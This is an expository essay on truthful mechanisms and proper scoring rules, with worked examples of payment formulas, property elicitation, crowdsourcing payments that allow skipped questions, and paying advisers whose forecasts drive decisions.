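Suppose *p*₀ = 0 and the seller wants to sell to every buyer whose value is above 5 dollars and to none whose value is below it. The integral is zero up to 5 and *t* − 5 after that, so *G*(*t*) = max(0, *t* − 5). A buyer with a value of 8 pays 8 − 3 = 5, and one with a value of 20 pays 20 − 15 = 5, as they would with an ordinary posted price. *G* has a corner at 5, so for a buyer with exactly that value the seller can choose any probability of sale, as long as he charges 5 dollars times that probability.

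If he instead charged each buyer the value she stated, the allocation would be the same for honest buyers, but a buyer with a value of 8 would say 5 and save 3 dollars.

For some allocation rules, no payments can make honest reporting optimal for everyone. Suppose a charity wants to give a good only to people who value it at between 3 and 7 dollars, because it expects those with higher values to buy their own. Someone who values the good at 5 dollars will ask for it only if it costs her at most 5 dollars more than going without. Someone who values it at 8 dollars will decline it only if it costs at least 8 dollars more, so no price satisfies both conditions.

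### More than one good

With several goods, the buyer's type is a function that specifies her value for every possible outcome. She may value a pair of shoes at 50 dollars and either shoe alone at nothing. Even with preferences like these, her surplus is an affine score, because her value for a given outcome is one entry in her type.

A mechanism is again truthful if and only if its allocations are subgradients of a convex function *G* that gives the honest buyer's surplus. Frongillo and Kash describe this result as essentially equivalent to Archer and Kleinberg's 2008 theorem. Frongillo and Kash's version doesn't assume outcome compactness, which the earlier theorem needs when the set of types isn't convex.

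Economists call an allocation rule implementable if some payments make it truthful. With several goods, comparing the types two at a time may not be enough to establish this. Suppose a housing office gives room A to the first of these types, room B to the second and room C to the third:

| | Value of room A | Value of room B | Value of room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Second type | 3 | 2 | 0 |
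| Third type | 0 | 3 | 2 |

If any two types swapped rooms, their total value would fall from 4 to 3. The rule therefore satisfies weak monotonicity, which requires that no such swap raise the total. But to keep the first type from claiming to be the third, room C must cost at least 1 more than room A. A must also cost at least 1 more than B to deter the second type, and B at least 1 more than C to deter the third. No prices satisfy all three conditions. Rochet showed that an allocation rule is implementable exactly when no cycle of types, however long, can raise its total value by having each type take the next one's allocation.

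Saks and Yu proved in 2005 that the pairwise condition is enough if the number of possible allocations is finite and the types form a convex set. In the housing example, a convex set would have to include the average of the three types, who values every room at 5/3. If the office gives her room A, swapping rooms with the second type would raise their total value by 1. The same is true of the third type if she gets room B, and of the first if she gets room C. So the pairwise test detects the problem once she is included.

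Frongillo and Kash prove this theorem geometrically. Weak monotonicity implies that the types receiving each allocation form a region with flat boundaries, and that these regions together form a partition called a power diagram. The same partition results from taking a finite set of planes and grouping types by which plane is highest. The height of the highest plane at each type is the convex function that the payments require.

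### Rival bidders

The theorem concerns a single agent, but it extends to several if each is considered separately with the others' reports held fixed. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a buyer's only rival bids 5, she faces a posted price of 5, and honesty is optimal for her. The same is true whatever the rival bids, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Some mechanisms make honesty optimal only on average, assuming rivals are honest. In those, the theorem applies to the buyer's expected allocation and payment.

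This reduction doesn't cover collusion. Suppose two bidders have values of $8 and $5. If both are honest, the first wins and pays $5. If the second agrees to bid zero, the first pays nothing, and they can share the $5 saved. The auction is still truthful because neither bidder could have gained by lying alone.

The reduction also does not determine which equilibrium the bidders will reach. If the bidder with a value of 5 bids 100 and the other bids zero, neither can gain by changing only her own bid, so the bidder who values the painting less gets it for free. Bidding honestly would have left the other bidder no better or worse off.

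### Whether the allocation fixes the payments

Once the allocation rule is fixed, the seller can choose only *p*₀ in Myerson's formula. Two truthful mechanisms with the same allocation rule must therefore charge each type the same amount, up to a constant. This result, called revenue equivalence, means in terms of convex functions that the subgradients determine *G* up to a constant.

Suppose two bidders have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction with honest bids, a bidder with value *t* wins with probability *t* and pays *t*/2 on average when she wins, so her expected payment is *t*²/2. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, bidding half one's value is an equilibrium. She again wins with probability *t* and pays *t*/2 when she wins, so her expected payment is the same. Bidders in the first-price auction don't bid their true values,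 but the formula still applies by the revelation principle.

Revenue equivalence can fail if the set of types has gaps. If the seller knows that the buyer's value is either 2 or 8 and wants to sell only when it is 8, any price from 2 to 8 is truthful. This is consistent with the finding that excluding types inside the hull creates no new truthful scores, because each of these prices would also be truthful for a buyer with a value of 5. She would buy at a price of 4 but not at 6, so the allocation rules differ at values that never occur.

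Frongillo and Kash work out how much freedom such gaps allow. In one of their examples, the possible types and the allocations are both 0, 1 and 2. We can read the types as values per unit and the allocations as numbers of units. If the buyer who gets nothing pays nothing, the payment for one unit can be anything from 0 to 1, and the payment for two can be anything from 1 to 3. Choosing one payment narrows the range for the other. If one unit costs 0.50, for example, two must cost between 1.50 and 2.50. Revenue is highest when the seller charges 1 for one unit and 3 for two.

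When the types form a convex set, there are no such ranges, and the truthful payments for every implementable allocation rule are unique up to a constant. For other sets, Frongillo and Kash give a test for uniqueness that is equivalent to one by Heydenreich and colleagues and also applies to affine scores that are not mechanisms.

### Turning a scoring rule into a mechanism

A forecaster has a probability for each outcome, and the payer assigns her a payment for each. In a randomised mechanism, the buyer has a value for each outcome, and the seller assigns a probability to each. Frongillo and Kash use this exchange of roles to convert one kind of rule into the other. The conversion relies on the convex conjugate of *G*, which is

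*G*\*(*p*) = the largest value, over all *t*, of *p* · *t* − *G*(*t*).

In their small example, a buyer values an item at *t*, between 0 and 1. The mechanism gives it to her with probability *t* and charges her *t*²/2, as the two auctions above do on average. Her surplus is *G*(*t*) = *t*² − *t*²/2 = *t*²/2. The conjugate is the largest value of *pt* − *t*²/2, which is *p*²/2, at *t* = *p*. Using this as the forecaster's convex function gives a score of *p* − *p*²/2 if the event happens and −*p*²/2 if it doesn't. This is half the Brier form, apart from an amount that depends only on the outcome.

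For instance, a buyer with a value of 0.6 gets the item with probability 0.6 and pays 0.18, which leaves her an expected surplus of 0.18. A forecaster who believes 0.6 receives 0.42 if the event happens and loses 0.18 if it does not, so she also expects 0.18. Taking the conjugate a second time returns the original *G*, and with it the mechanism. (At reports of exactly 0 or 1, the curve has more than one subgradient, so one must choose the limit of the subgradients in between.)

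The two functions match here only because *G* is quadratic. The logarithmic score corresponds to a mechanism that selects each outcome with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the buyer's value for it. If she values one outcome at ln 4, or about 1.39, and the other at zero, she gets the first with probability 0.8. The price of a lottery is the negative of its Shannon entropy, so lotteries with more predictable results cost more. This one costs −0.50, which means that the seller pays her 50 cents, though he can add the same constant to every price. (Frongillo and Kash print the price with the opposite sign, which contradicts their own construction and would not be truthful.)

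They illustrate the connection with a gambler who honestly forecasts the roll of fair dice and will be paid according to a proper scoring rule. Before the roll, the casino offers her a choice of dice through the corresponding mechanism. She now values each possible roll at the score it would earn her. If she reports these values honestly, the mechanism assigns her the fair dice at a price equal to her expected score, so she expects to make nothing overall.

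Fiat and colleagues had already found a way to convert between mechanisms and scoring rules, but their scoring rule needed one more outcome than the original mechanism. The new construction doesn't need the extra outcome. Frongillo and Kash still call their contributions to mechanism design "more modest" than those to scoring rules. They remove one technical assumption from Archer and Kleinberg's theorem and simplify several proofs, but claim no significant new results on implementability or revenue equivalence. That seems fair, since a seller who already knew Myerson's formula would not change his prices after reading their paper.

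### What this means for hiring an evaluator

An employer can use the same formula to buy an evaluator's work when only the evaluator knows her costs. Suppose grading an essay costs a grader *c* dollars, somewhere between 0 and 10, and the employer wants to assign her 100 − 10*c* essays. If he reimburses the cost she states, a grader whose true cost is 4 will claim 7, grade 30 essays and make a profit of 90 dollars.

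To make the grader report her cost honestly, he must pay her total cost of grading plus the integral of the number of essays assigned, taken from her cost per essay up to 10. If her cost is 4 dollars per essay, he pays 240 dollars for grading 60 essays plus 180 dollars. Once he has chosen how many essays to assign at each cost, he can change the payments only by adding the same fixed sum to all of them. A bonus for stating a low cost, for example, would make the grader understate her cost.

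If 180 dollars is too much extra to pay the grader with a cost of 4, he has to change how he assigns the essays. The extra payment depends on how many essays he would have given to graders with higher costs, because she could pretend to be one of them. If he stops hiring anyone whose cost is above 7, the extra payment falls to 135 dollars, even though she still grades 60 essays.

All of this works because the grader cares how many essays she gets. If the employer asks the grader whether an essay is good and she does not care what happens to it, no decision about the essay can give her a reason to be honest. Payments based on her verdict alone don't help either, because she will give whichever verdict pays more.

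## A rater asked for a grade or a summary instead of a full belief

A grader who does not care what happens to an essay can have a reason to be honest if the payer later learns whether it was good, for instance from an examiner who rereads it. The payer could ask her for the probability that it is good and apply a proper scoring rule. Often, though, he only has to decide whether to pass it, and many graders would find it easier to choose a grade than to say whether the probability is 0.71 or 0.74. He can reward honesty as easily for some of these shorter answers as for a probability, but for others no payment makes honesty optimal.

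A property is a summary of the agent's type, such as a mean, a median or a grade, that the payer asks for instead of the full type. Frongillo and Kash define it as a rule that assigns each type one or more correct reports. A payment elicits the property if, for every type, the reports that maximise the agent's expected payment are exactly the correct ones.

### Straight stretches in the curve

The menu of three weather contracts already elicits a property, namely whether a forecaster's belief is below 0.4, above 0.6 or in between. The menu suits a payer who only wants to know that, though it was a poor way to learn the exact belief.

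Theorem 4.5 of Frongillo and Kash covers all such cases. Let *A*(*r*, *t*) be the expected payment of an agent of type *t* who reports *r*, and suppose that no report is redundant, meaning that no report is correct only where some other report is correct too. Then *A* elicits the property if and only if there is a convex function *G*, and each report *r* has its own subgradient φ(*r*), such that *r* is correct for exactly those types at which φ(*r*) is a subgradient of *G*, and

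*A*(*r*, *t*) = *G*(*t*ᵣ) + φ(*r*) · (*t* − *t*ᵣ).

Here *t*ᵣ is any type for which *r* is correct. For example, the rain contract has slope 10, so the formula gives 8 + 10(*t* − 0.8) starting from a belief of 0.8 and 10 + 10(*t* − 1) starting from a belief of 1, both of which equal 10*t*.

The starting point makes no difference because *G* is straight across all the types that share a correct report. If a line touches *G* at two types and never rises above it, then between those types *G* can't fall below the line, and it can't rise above the line because it is convex. The payer therefore needs a convex function that is straight exactly where different types have the same correct report. The theorem for full beliefs is the special case in which the correct report is the type itself.

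### Means and medians

Suppose an engineer thinks a repair will take one day with probability 0.3, two days with probability 0.3 and ten days with probability 0.4. Her mean is 4.9 days and her median is two.

If the payer deducts the squared error of the rater's estimate from a fixed fee, the rater should report her mean. For an estimate *r* and an actual time *x*, the squared error is *r*² − 2*rx* + *x*². She can't affect the last term, so she maximizes the expected value of 2*rx* − *r*², which is 2*rm* − *r*² if her mean is *m*. This is highest at *r* = *m*, where it equals *m*². So *G* is the square of the mean. It has the same value for every belief with a mean of 4.9, however spread out. Any other strictly convex function of the mean would also work.

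If he deducts the absolute error instead, she should report the median. Raising her estimate by a day saves her a dollar if the repair takes at least that much longer and costs her a dollar if it doesn't, so she keeps raising it as long as she thinks the repair is more likely than not to take longer. An estimate of two days has an expected error of 3.5 days, compared with 4.08 for an estimate of 4.9. Sometimes several reports are correct. If she thinks the repair is equally likely to take one day or three, every number from one to three is a median and has an expected error of one day.

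A payer who asks only how long the repair will take may therefore hear "two" or "4.9" from the same honest engineer, depending on how he pays her. He can also get other percentiles by charging her different rates for overestimates and underestimates. If each day of overestimation costs her 19 times as much as a day of underestimation, she does best to report the time by which she thinks the repair has a 5% chance of being finished.

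### Summaries that no payment can elicit

The payer might also ask for the variance of the engineer's belief to learn how uncertain she is. Suppose one engineer is certain that the repair will take one day and another is certain that it will take eleven, so both have a variance of zero. A third thinks the two times equally likely, so her variance is 25. The first engineer will report honestly only if a report of zero pays more than a report of 25 when the repair takes one day. The second will do so only if zero also pays more when the repair takes eleven days. But then the third engineer earns more by reporting zero in either case, so she will claim to be certain.

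The same argument works for any property. If two beliefs share a correct report, every mixture of them must share it too, because *G* is straight between them. Frongillo and Kash note that earlier work had used this test to rule out the variance, skewness and kurtosis. It also rules out some natural grading schemes. For instance, a payer can't elicit an honest report of whether an essay is a "clear case" or "borderline" if "clear" covers both essays that are almost certainly good and those that are almost certainly bad.

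Confidence intervals fail for a different reason. A belief spread over a continuous range has many 90% intervals, such as the one from the 5th to the 95th percentile and the one from the lowest possible value to the 90th. But a convex function on a finite-dimensional space has a unique subgradient almost everywhere, so an elicitable property without redundant reports has only one correct value for almost every type. Frongillo and Kash use this to show that no payment can make all the 90% intervals, and no other reports, optimal.

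The obvious remedy is to ask for the shortest interval. Frongillo and Kash show that this fails too, which settled an open question. In their example, an expert's belief is spread over three stretches:

| Range of outcomes | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 − *c* |
| 1 to 2 | *c* |
| 4 to 6 | 0.5 |

Suppose the payer asks for the length of the shortest interval that contains half the probability. If *c* is zero, the answer is 1. If *c* is any positive number below 0.5, the answer is 2, because the interval must run from 0 to 2 or from 4 to 6. The expected gain from reporting 2 instead of 1 must therefore be negative at *c* = 0 and positive as soon as *c* is above zero. But expected payments are linear in the probabilities, so the gain changes smoothly with *c* and can't jump from negative to positive. The same argument rules out asking for the shortest interval itself, or for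 intervals with other amounts of probability, as long as the expert might hold beliefs like these.

A payer who needs an interval can still ask for the 5th and 95th percentiles. These bound a 90% interval, though it may be much longer than the shortest 90% interval.

### How many numbers to ask for instead

The payer can also work out the variance from other answers. He asks the engineer for the mean of the repair time and the mean of its square, pays for each answer based on its squared error, and subtracts the square of the first answer from the second. The engineer who thinks one day and eleven days are equally likely reports 6 and 61, so the variance is 61 − 36 = 25.

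*Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) defines the elicitation complexity of a property as the number of dimensions needed for such indirect elicitation. It proves tight bounds on this number for the variance, financial risk measures, entropy and norms, among others. Some restriction on the intermediate reports is necessary, since one sufficiently long decimal could encode several numbers. The bounds are therefore relative to "identifiable" properties, roughly those that an equation in expected values can determine.

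Another way to reduce the number of questions is to observe more outcomes. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) points out that the payer can elicit the variance with a single question if he can score the answer against two independent observations. Half the squared difference between the observations has an expected value equal to the variance, so he can reduce the payment by the squared distance between the report and that quantity. In the engineer's case, two similar repairs have a 50% chance of taking equally long and a 50% chance of differing by ten days. Half the squared difference is then 0 or 50, with an average of 25.

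The saving can be much larger. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the payer wants to know how concentrated the expert's belief is, measured by the square root of the sum of her squared probabilities. If he has only one observation, he has to ask for nine numbers, which is her entire belief, but with two observations he can ask for just one number, because the sum of the squared probabilities is the chance that the observations match. This only helps when he can observe the same kind of event twice under the same conditions, which he can't do with tomorrow's weather.

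### Paying for a grade

Suppose the payer wants one of three grades for a piece of work: fail, refer to a specialist, or pass. Let *p* be the grader's probability that it is sound. He wants "fail" if *p* is below 0.3, "pass" if it is above 0.7 and "refer" in between. Three straight lines that cross at those cut-offs are 0.3 − *p* for fail, 0 for refer and *p* − 0.7 for pass. The heights of each line at *p* = 1 and *p* = 0 give the payments:

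| Grade | Paid if sound | Paid if unsound | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.3 − *p* |
| Refer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass | 0.30 | −0.70 | *p* − 0.7 |

A grader with a belief of 0.9 expects to gain 20 cents by passing the work, to gain nothing by referring it, and to lose 60 cents by failing it. A grader with a belief of 0.6 expects to lose 10 cents by passing it, so she refers it.

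The payer can avoid negative payments by adding 70 cents to every entry. He then pays a dollar for a correct verdict, nothing for a wrong one, and 70 cents for a referral. If he raises the referral fee to 80 cents, the cut-offs move to 0.2 and 0.8. If he lowers it below 50 cents, nobody refers anything, because even a grader who is completely unsure expects 50 cents from guessing.

No payment can make a rater prefer one grade over the other exactly at a cut-off. At 0.7, "refer" and "pass" must have the same expected payment, so the payment can't enforce an instruction such as "pass at 0.7 or above" at 0.7 itself. Frongillo and Kash show that, for the same reason, no payment elicits a number rounded down to the nearest integer.

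When the belief is a single probability, truthful payments exist for any division into intervals, provided each grade gets one interval. With more than two outcomes, only some divisions work. Lambert and Shoham (2009) studied multiple-choice questions about uncertain events and gave necessary and sufficient conditions for truthful payments to exist. In Frongillo and Kash's version, which also covers types that are not probabilities, a finite list of reports is elicitable if and only if the sets of types for which each report is correct are the cells of a power diagram, the kind of partition they use to prove Saks and Yu's theorem.

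To draw one, the payer chooses a point, called a site, and a weight for each report. Each type then belongs to the report for which the squared distance to the site, minus the weight, is smallest. For the three grades, the sites are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the weights are 0.55, 0 and −0.45. A belief of 0.2 gives −0.06 for fail, 0.04 for refer and 0.54 for pass, so it belongs to fail. These distances lead back to payments because *t*² appears in every one of them and cancels when we compare them. What remains is a straight line for each report, and the nearest site corresponds to the highest line. (Frongillo and Witkowski use the same diagrams to describe mechanisms that compare raters' reports with each other.)

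A reasonable-looking instruction can fail this test. Suppose an essay may turn out to be plagiarised, good or poor. The payer tells the grader to answer "plagiarised" if she thinks plagiarism at least as likely as not, and otherwise to answer "good" or "poor", whichever is likelier. Each answer covers a convex set of beliefs, so the mixing argument does not rule the instruction out. But "plagiarised" and "good" must have equal expected payments whenever the probability of plagiarism is one half, so the difference between their expected payments can depend only on that probability. The same is true of "plagiarised" and "poor". The difference between "good" and "poor" therefore also depends only on the probability of plagiarism, and the grader has no reason to compare how likely those two are. The payer can fix this by asking every grader, even one who suspects plagiarism, both whether plagiarism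 is at least as likely as not and whether "good" or "poor" is likelier. He pays a dollar for a correct answer about plagiarism and another if the essay turns out to match her choice of "good" or "poor".

The diagram also limits how he can vary the payments. If he asks which of the three outcomes is likeliest, the bonus for a correct answer has to be the same for all three. A larger bonus for correctly naming plagiarism would make graders name it even when they think another outcome slightly likelier. Frongillo and Kash state a general result of this kind for diagrams in which no more cells meet at a corner than necessary. (As printed, it also covers a single probability, where it is false. The payer could triple both payments for a pass in the table above without moving either cut-off.)

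If he asks the grader for both a verdict and her confidence in it, she may earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and she thinks the first two are equally likely and the third is certainly wrong. He pays 40 cents for a correct answer and uses the Brier form to score the probability she gives of being correct. If she chooses the first answer and honestly reports 0.5, she expects 95 cents, with 20 from the answer and 75 from the confidence report. If she chooses the third and reports zero, she expects a full dollar because she is sure that answer is wrong.

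*How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?* (2026) avoids this by having people report on every possible choice and adding up the squared errors. In this example, the grader would give a probability for each of the three answers, and her score would not depend on which one she chose. Any reward for a correct answer, however small, would then make her choose the one she thinks is most likely.

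### A worker who may skip questions

So far the payer has learned the outcome of every item he asked about. Someone who hires people online to label thousands of photographs can't check them all, but he can mix in a few test questions whose answers he already knows. If the worker can't tell which questions are tests, she has to treat every question as a possible test. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) uses this method to pay workers who may skip questions they are unsure about. The payer chooses a threshold *T* and wants an answer only when the worker's confidence in it is above *T*.

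If there are *n* test questions and she gets *C* of them right, their mechanism pays μ*T*^(*n* − *C*) as long as none of her answers to the test questions is wrong. One wrong answer reduces the payment to zero. (A fixed minimum can be added without affecting the incentives.) The table shows the payments for *n* = 3, *T* = 0.5 and μ = $8, next to a milder rule that adds up separate payments for each question:

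| Result on the three test questions | Shah and Zhou's payment | Additive payment |
|---|---|---|
| Three right | $8 | $8.00 |
| Two right, one skipped | $4 | $6.67 |
| One right, two skipped | $2 | $5.33 |
| Three skipped | $1 | $4.00 |
| Two right, one wrong | 0 | $5.33 |
| One wrong, two skipped | 0 | $2.67 |
| Three wrong | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she has answered two of the test questions with confidence 0.9 and 0.8, so she thinks both are right with probability 0.72. If she skips the third, she expects 0.72 × 4 = $2.88. If she answers it with confidence *q*, she expects 0.72 × 8 × *q* dollars, which is more than $2.88 only if *q* is above 0.5. The 0.72 cancels, so her earlier answers don't affect the decision. She also doesn't need to know which questions are tests, because the comparison is the same for every possible set of three.

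This relies on Shah and Zhou's assumption that her confidence in one answer is independent of her confidence in the others. Suppose she isn't sure what the Golden Gate Bridge looks like. She may give her third answer a 45% chance of being right overall but a 60% chance if the first two are right. The third answer affects her payment only in that case, so she will answer it even though the payer wanted her to skip it.

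### Why no other payment satisfies the axiom

The additive rule is also truthful, so truthfulness alone doesn't require such a harsh payment rule. Shah and Zhou add the no-free-lunch axiom, which requires the minimum payment when a worker gets every attempted test question wrong. The additive rule violates this axiom because it pays $2.67 for one wrong answer and two skips. Shah and Zhou prove that, for given highest and lowest payments, their mechanism is the only truthful one that satisfies the axiom.

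The proof starts from a worker whose confidence in her answer to one question is exactly *T*. She must expect the same payment whether she answers or skips it, since otherwise someone slightly above or below *T* would make the wrong choice. Her expected payment is an average over the possible results of her other answers. Shah and Zhou show that, because the equality must hold whatever her confidence in those answers, it also holds for each set of results separately. With *T* = 0.5, the payment for a skip is always halfway between the payments for a right and a wrong answer, with everything else unchanged.

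1. By the axiom, one wrong answer and two skips pay nothing.
2. Replace one of those skips with an answer. The payments for getting it right and getting it wrong must average zero, and neither can be negative, so both are zero.
3. Replace the other skip in the same way. Every result with at least one wrong answer therefore pays nothing.
4. Since a wrong answer pays nothing, a right answer must pay twice as much as a skip. Three right answers pay $8, so replacing them with skips one at a time gives $4, $2 and $1.

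The proof uses the axiom only for a worker who attempts a single test question, so an apparently weaker axiom would be enough. Frongillo and Kash make the same point in a shorter proof based on power diagrams. (Their version treats the expected payment as linear in the worker's list of confidences. When she answers all three questions it is 8*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃, which is not linear in them, so Shah and Zhou's longer argument is the safer one.)

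The payer still has to pay a worker who skips everything, which is why three skips earn a dollar. If they earned nothing, a worker with no confidence in any of her answers would guess, because guessing would give her a chance of some money.

Shah and Zhou's rule appeals to payers mainly because it pays little to people who answer at random. On yes-or-no questions, a random guesser earns $4 on average under the additive rule and $1 under theirs. With ten test questions, the average is still $4 under the additive rule but less than a cent under theirs. Shah and Zhou prove that no truthful mechanism with the same highest and lowest payments pays such workers less.

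### One slip costs everything

The same feature also penalizes careful workers. A worker who is 90% sure of each of her three answers has a 27% chance of receiving nothing. She expects $5.83, compared with $7.20 under the additive rule, and her payment is far less predictable. A mistake in the payer's answer key would also leave everyone who answered that question correctly with nothing.

Shah and Zhou reply that a task takes a few minutes and pays some tens of cents, and that workers do tens or hundreds of tasks a day, so their hourly earnings soon settle close to the average. That is a fair answer for small, frequent tasks, but not for a reviewer who does one long job a month. They also suggest that more test questions would make payments less variable. For the worker who is 90% sure of everything, more questions at first make payments more variable, since going from three test questions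 to seven raises her chance of receiving nothing to 52%.

The harshness can also distort her answers. If she values money by its square root, she compares 2.83*q* with 2 when deciding whether to answer the third question, and skips it unless she is at least 71% sure. As with a forecaster, a payer who knows her attitude to risk can correct for this, and Shah and Zhou include an extension that does so.

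They also describe a version with several levels of confidence, which softens the penalty. In one of their experiments, the payment started at 5.9 cents, and each test question multiplied it as follows:

| Worker's choice | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely sure | 1.5 | 0 |
| Moderately sure | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Skip | 1 | 1 |

A worker should skip a question if her confidence is below about 56% and claim to be absolutely sure only if it is above about 83%. If she is 90% sure, answering "absolutely sure" multiplies her expected payment by 1.35, and "moderately sure" multiplies it by 1.31. By choosing "moderately sure", she gives up about 3% of her expected payment, but a wrong answer costs her half the payment instead of all of it. The payer then gets a report that slightly understates her confidence.

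Skipping a question also doesn't reveal a worker's partial knowledge. Someone who can't name a dog's breed may still rule out seven of ten options. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) therefore proposes that workers select every option they think could be correct. With finite payments, this can't work for every possible belief. A worker who gives an option one chance in a million expects almost the same payments as one who rules it out, so the payer has to assume that workers give at least some minimum probability to any option they haven't ruled out.

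### What happened when workers used it

Shah and Zhou tested their payments between June and October 2013 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for money. They set nine tasks, including recognising the Golden Gate Bridge in 21 photographs, naming the breeds of dogs in 85 photographs and transcribing short audio clips. Each task had three groups of 35 workers, making 945 completed tasks in all. The first group received a fixed amount per correct test answer and could not skip questions, the second could skip, and the third could skip and also state their confidence. Only workers with at least 100 earlier tasks and an approval rate of at least 95% could take part.

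The bonuses were small. In the bridge task, the ordinary bonus was 5 cents for each of three test questions. When skipping was allowed, the bonus started at 5.9 cents and grew by half with each correct answer, to a maximum of about 20 cents.

Among the questions that workers attempted, the error rate was much lower when they could skip or state their confidence, and answers given with more confidence were more often right. The total cost was about the same, and slightly lower in most tasks. Because skipping also leaves fewer answers, Shah and Zhou combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. The combined answers also usually had fewer errors when workers could skip, in many cases half as many or fewer. None of the workers who sent comments complained.

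These results support the skip option more than the particular payment. Workers who could skip also had a different bonus, and no group had the skip option with an additive bonus, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Shah and Zhou call the experiment preliminary. They don't expect moderate changes in the amounts to alter the results much, because people who work under a payment rule for a few minutes to earn a few cents don't work out the best response to it. They expect truthfulness to matter once a platform adopts a rule permanently and workers have time to look for ways around it, which a short experiment could not test.

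## An adviser whose report decides what is done

A labelling platform can base workers' pay on a few test questions because their answers don't affect which questions are tests. An adviser's report often affects which of her forecasts the payer can check, because he acts on the report and sees only the result of what he did. Suppose he can fund one of two projects, and she believes that A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. He asks her for both probabilities, funds the project with the higher one, and pays her the quadratic score for her forecast of that project.

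If she is honest, he funds A and she expects a score of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If she says that A has no chance and reports B honestly, he funds B and she expects 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. The quadratic score would be proper for either project alone, but it gives a higher expected score for results that are easier to predict, and B is almost certain to fail. He also never finds out that she lied about A, because he doesn't fund it.

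### Every proper score for a given way of choosing

Othman and Sandholm studied this problem in 2010 for a payer who always takes the option with the highest reported chance of success. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, then characterised the proper scores for any rule the payer might use to choose, including randomised rules. Frongillo and Kash derive the same result from their theorem on affine scores.

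The adviser's type is now a table *P* with a row for each option, where *P*ᵢ,ₒ is the probability of outcome *o* if the payer chooses option *i*. She reports a table *Q*. He chooses option *i* with probability *D*ᵢ(*Q*) and pays her *S*ᵢ,ₒ(*Q*), so she expects

Σ *D*ᵢ(*Q*) *P*ᵢ,ₒ *S*ᵢ,ₒ(*Q*),

summed over all options and outcomes. For a given report this is linear in *P*, so the theorem applies. Her expected payment must equal *G*(*Q*) + *G*_Q : (*P* − *Q*), where *G* is convex, *G*_Q is a subgradient of *G* at *Q*, and the colon means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Matching the two expressions gives, for every option with a positive chance of being chosen,

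*S*ᵢ,ₒ(*Q*) = *G*(*Q*) − *G*_Q : *Q* + *G*_Q,ᵢ,ₒ / *D*ᵢ(*Q*).

As before, *G*(*Q*) is what an honest adviser expects to earn. Only the last term depends on which option the payer chose and how it turned out. For an honest adviser, the last term averages *G*_Q : *Q*, and the middle term subtracts this amount, leaving an expected total of *G*(*Q*).

Dividing an option's score by the probability that the payer chooses it makes up for how seldom he tries it. If he chooses B one time in ten, a mistake about B can affect the adviser's payment only one time in ten, so it must count ten times as much when it does. The two factors cancel, so her expected payment is the same as if he tried every option and scored them all.

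If an option has no chance of being chosen, its entries in *G*_Q must be zero, and the payer can promise any score for it because he will never pay it. Suppose two advisers both give A a chance of 0.6, but one gives B 0.1 and the other gives it 0.2. Under the highest-chance rule both tables lead to A, and since the advisers agree about A, they expect the same payment from any given table. If one table paid more, both would submit it, so they cannot both have a strict reason to submit their own.

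Chen and Kash prove that strictness fails in this way whenever two beliefs lead to the same choice probabilities and differ only about options the payer won't choose. If every option always has some chance of being chosen, any strictly convex *G* gives a strictly proper score. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that strict incentives require a completely mixed choice, one that never rules an option out.

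### What a small random choice costs

Suppose the payer funds the project with the higher reported chance 90% of the time and the other project 10% of the time. The simplest score for this rule is the quadratic score for the funded project, divided by the probability with which he chose it. Here *G* is the sum of the two projects' quadratic curves, and a suitable subgradient makes the first two terms of the formula cancel. An honest adviser expects 0.52 from A and 0.82 from B, for a total of 1.34. If she reports that A has no chance, she expects −0.20 from A and 0.82 from B, for a total of 0.62.

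The table shows what an honest adviser might receive, in dollars, with this rule and with one that funds the weaker project only 1% of the time:

| Result | Probability (10% rule) | Payment | Probability (1% rule) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.594 | 0.69 |
| A fails | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.396 | 0.28 |
| B succeeds | 0.01 | −6.20 | 0.001 | −62.00 |
| B fails | 0.09 | 9.80 | 0.009 | 98.00 |

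Her average payment is $1.34 in both cases, but the standard deviation is $2.75 under the 10% rule and $9.42 under the 1% rule. The standard deviation would be 20 cents if he always funded A and paid the undivided score. Random choice also lowers the chance that the funded project succeeds, from 60% to 55% under the 10% rule and to 59.5% under the 1% rule. He can reduce this loss only by making her payment vary more.

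He can reduce the spread by choosing a different subgradient. Whatever happens, he pays her the $1.34 that her report implies, and he divides only the difference between her actual score and the score she expected for that project. The standard deviations fall to $1.53 and $4.80. These are the smallest possible for this *G*, but they still grow without limit as the random choice becomes rarer.

One of Chen and Kash's examples avoids large payments altogether. The payer chooses each option with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success, so he funds A six times out of seven. The adviser receives $1.03 if the funded project succeeds and loses 37 cents if it fails, whichever project it is. This is strictly proper, but the chance of success falls to 53%. (It also shows that the requirement of a completely mixed choice has a small exception. An option reported as hopeless is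 never chosen, but *G* is level in that direction at exactly that report, so honesty remains strictly optimal.)

The payer must also keep his word, even after reading that B will almost certainly fail, when he would rather fund A. If the adviser expects him to fund A anyway, the original problem returns. Someone must also bear the risk of the large payments. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that shifts this risk from a market's organiser to a risk-neutral third party.

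### Paying the adviser a share of the result

A payer who only wants to know which option is best doesn't need to choose at random. Othman and Sandholm's score for the highest-chance rule pays 2*q* − *q*² if the chosen project succeeds and −*q*² if it fails, where *q* is its reported chance of success. An honest adviser expects *q*², which is 0.36 if he funds A and 0.01 if he funds B, so she no longer wants to steer him to B. She also expects strictly less if she misreports A's chance. But she could report 0.5 for B and be paid the same, because he would still fund A.

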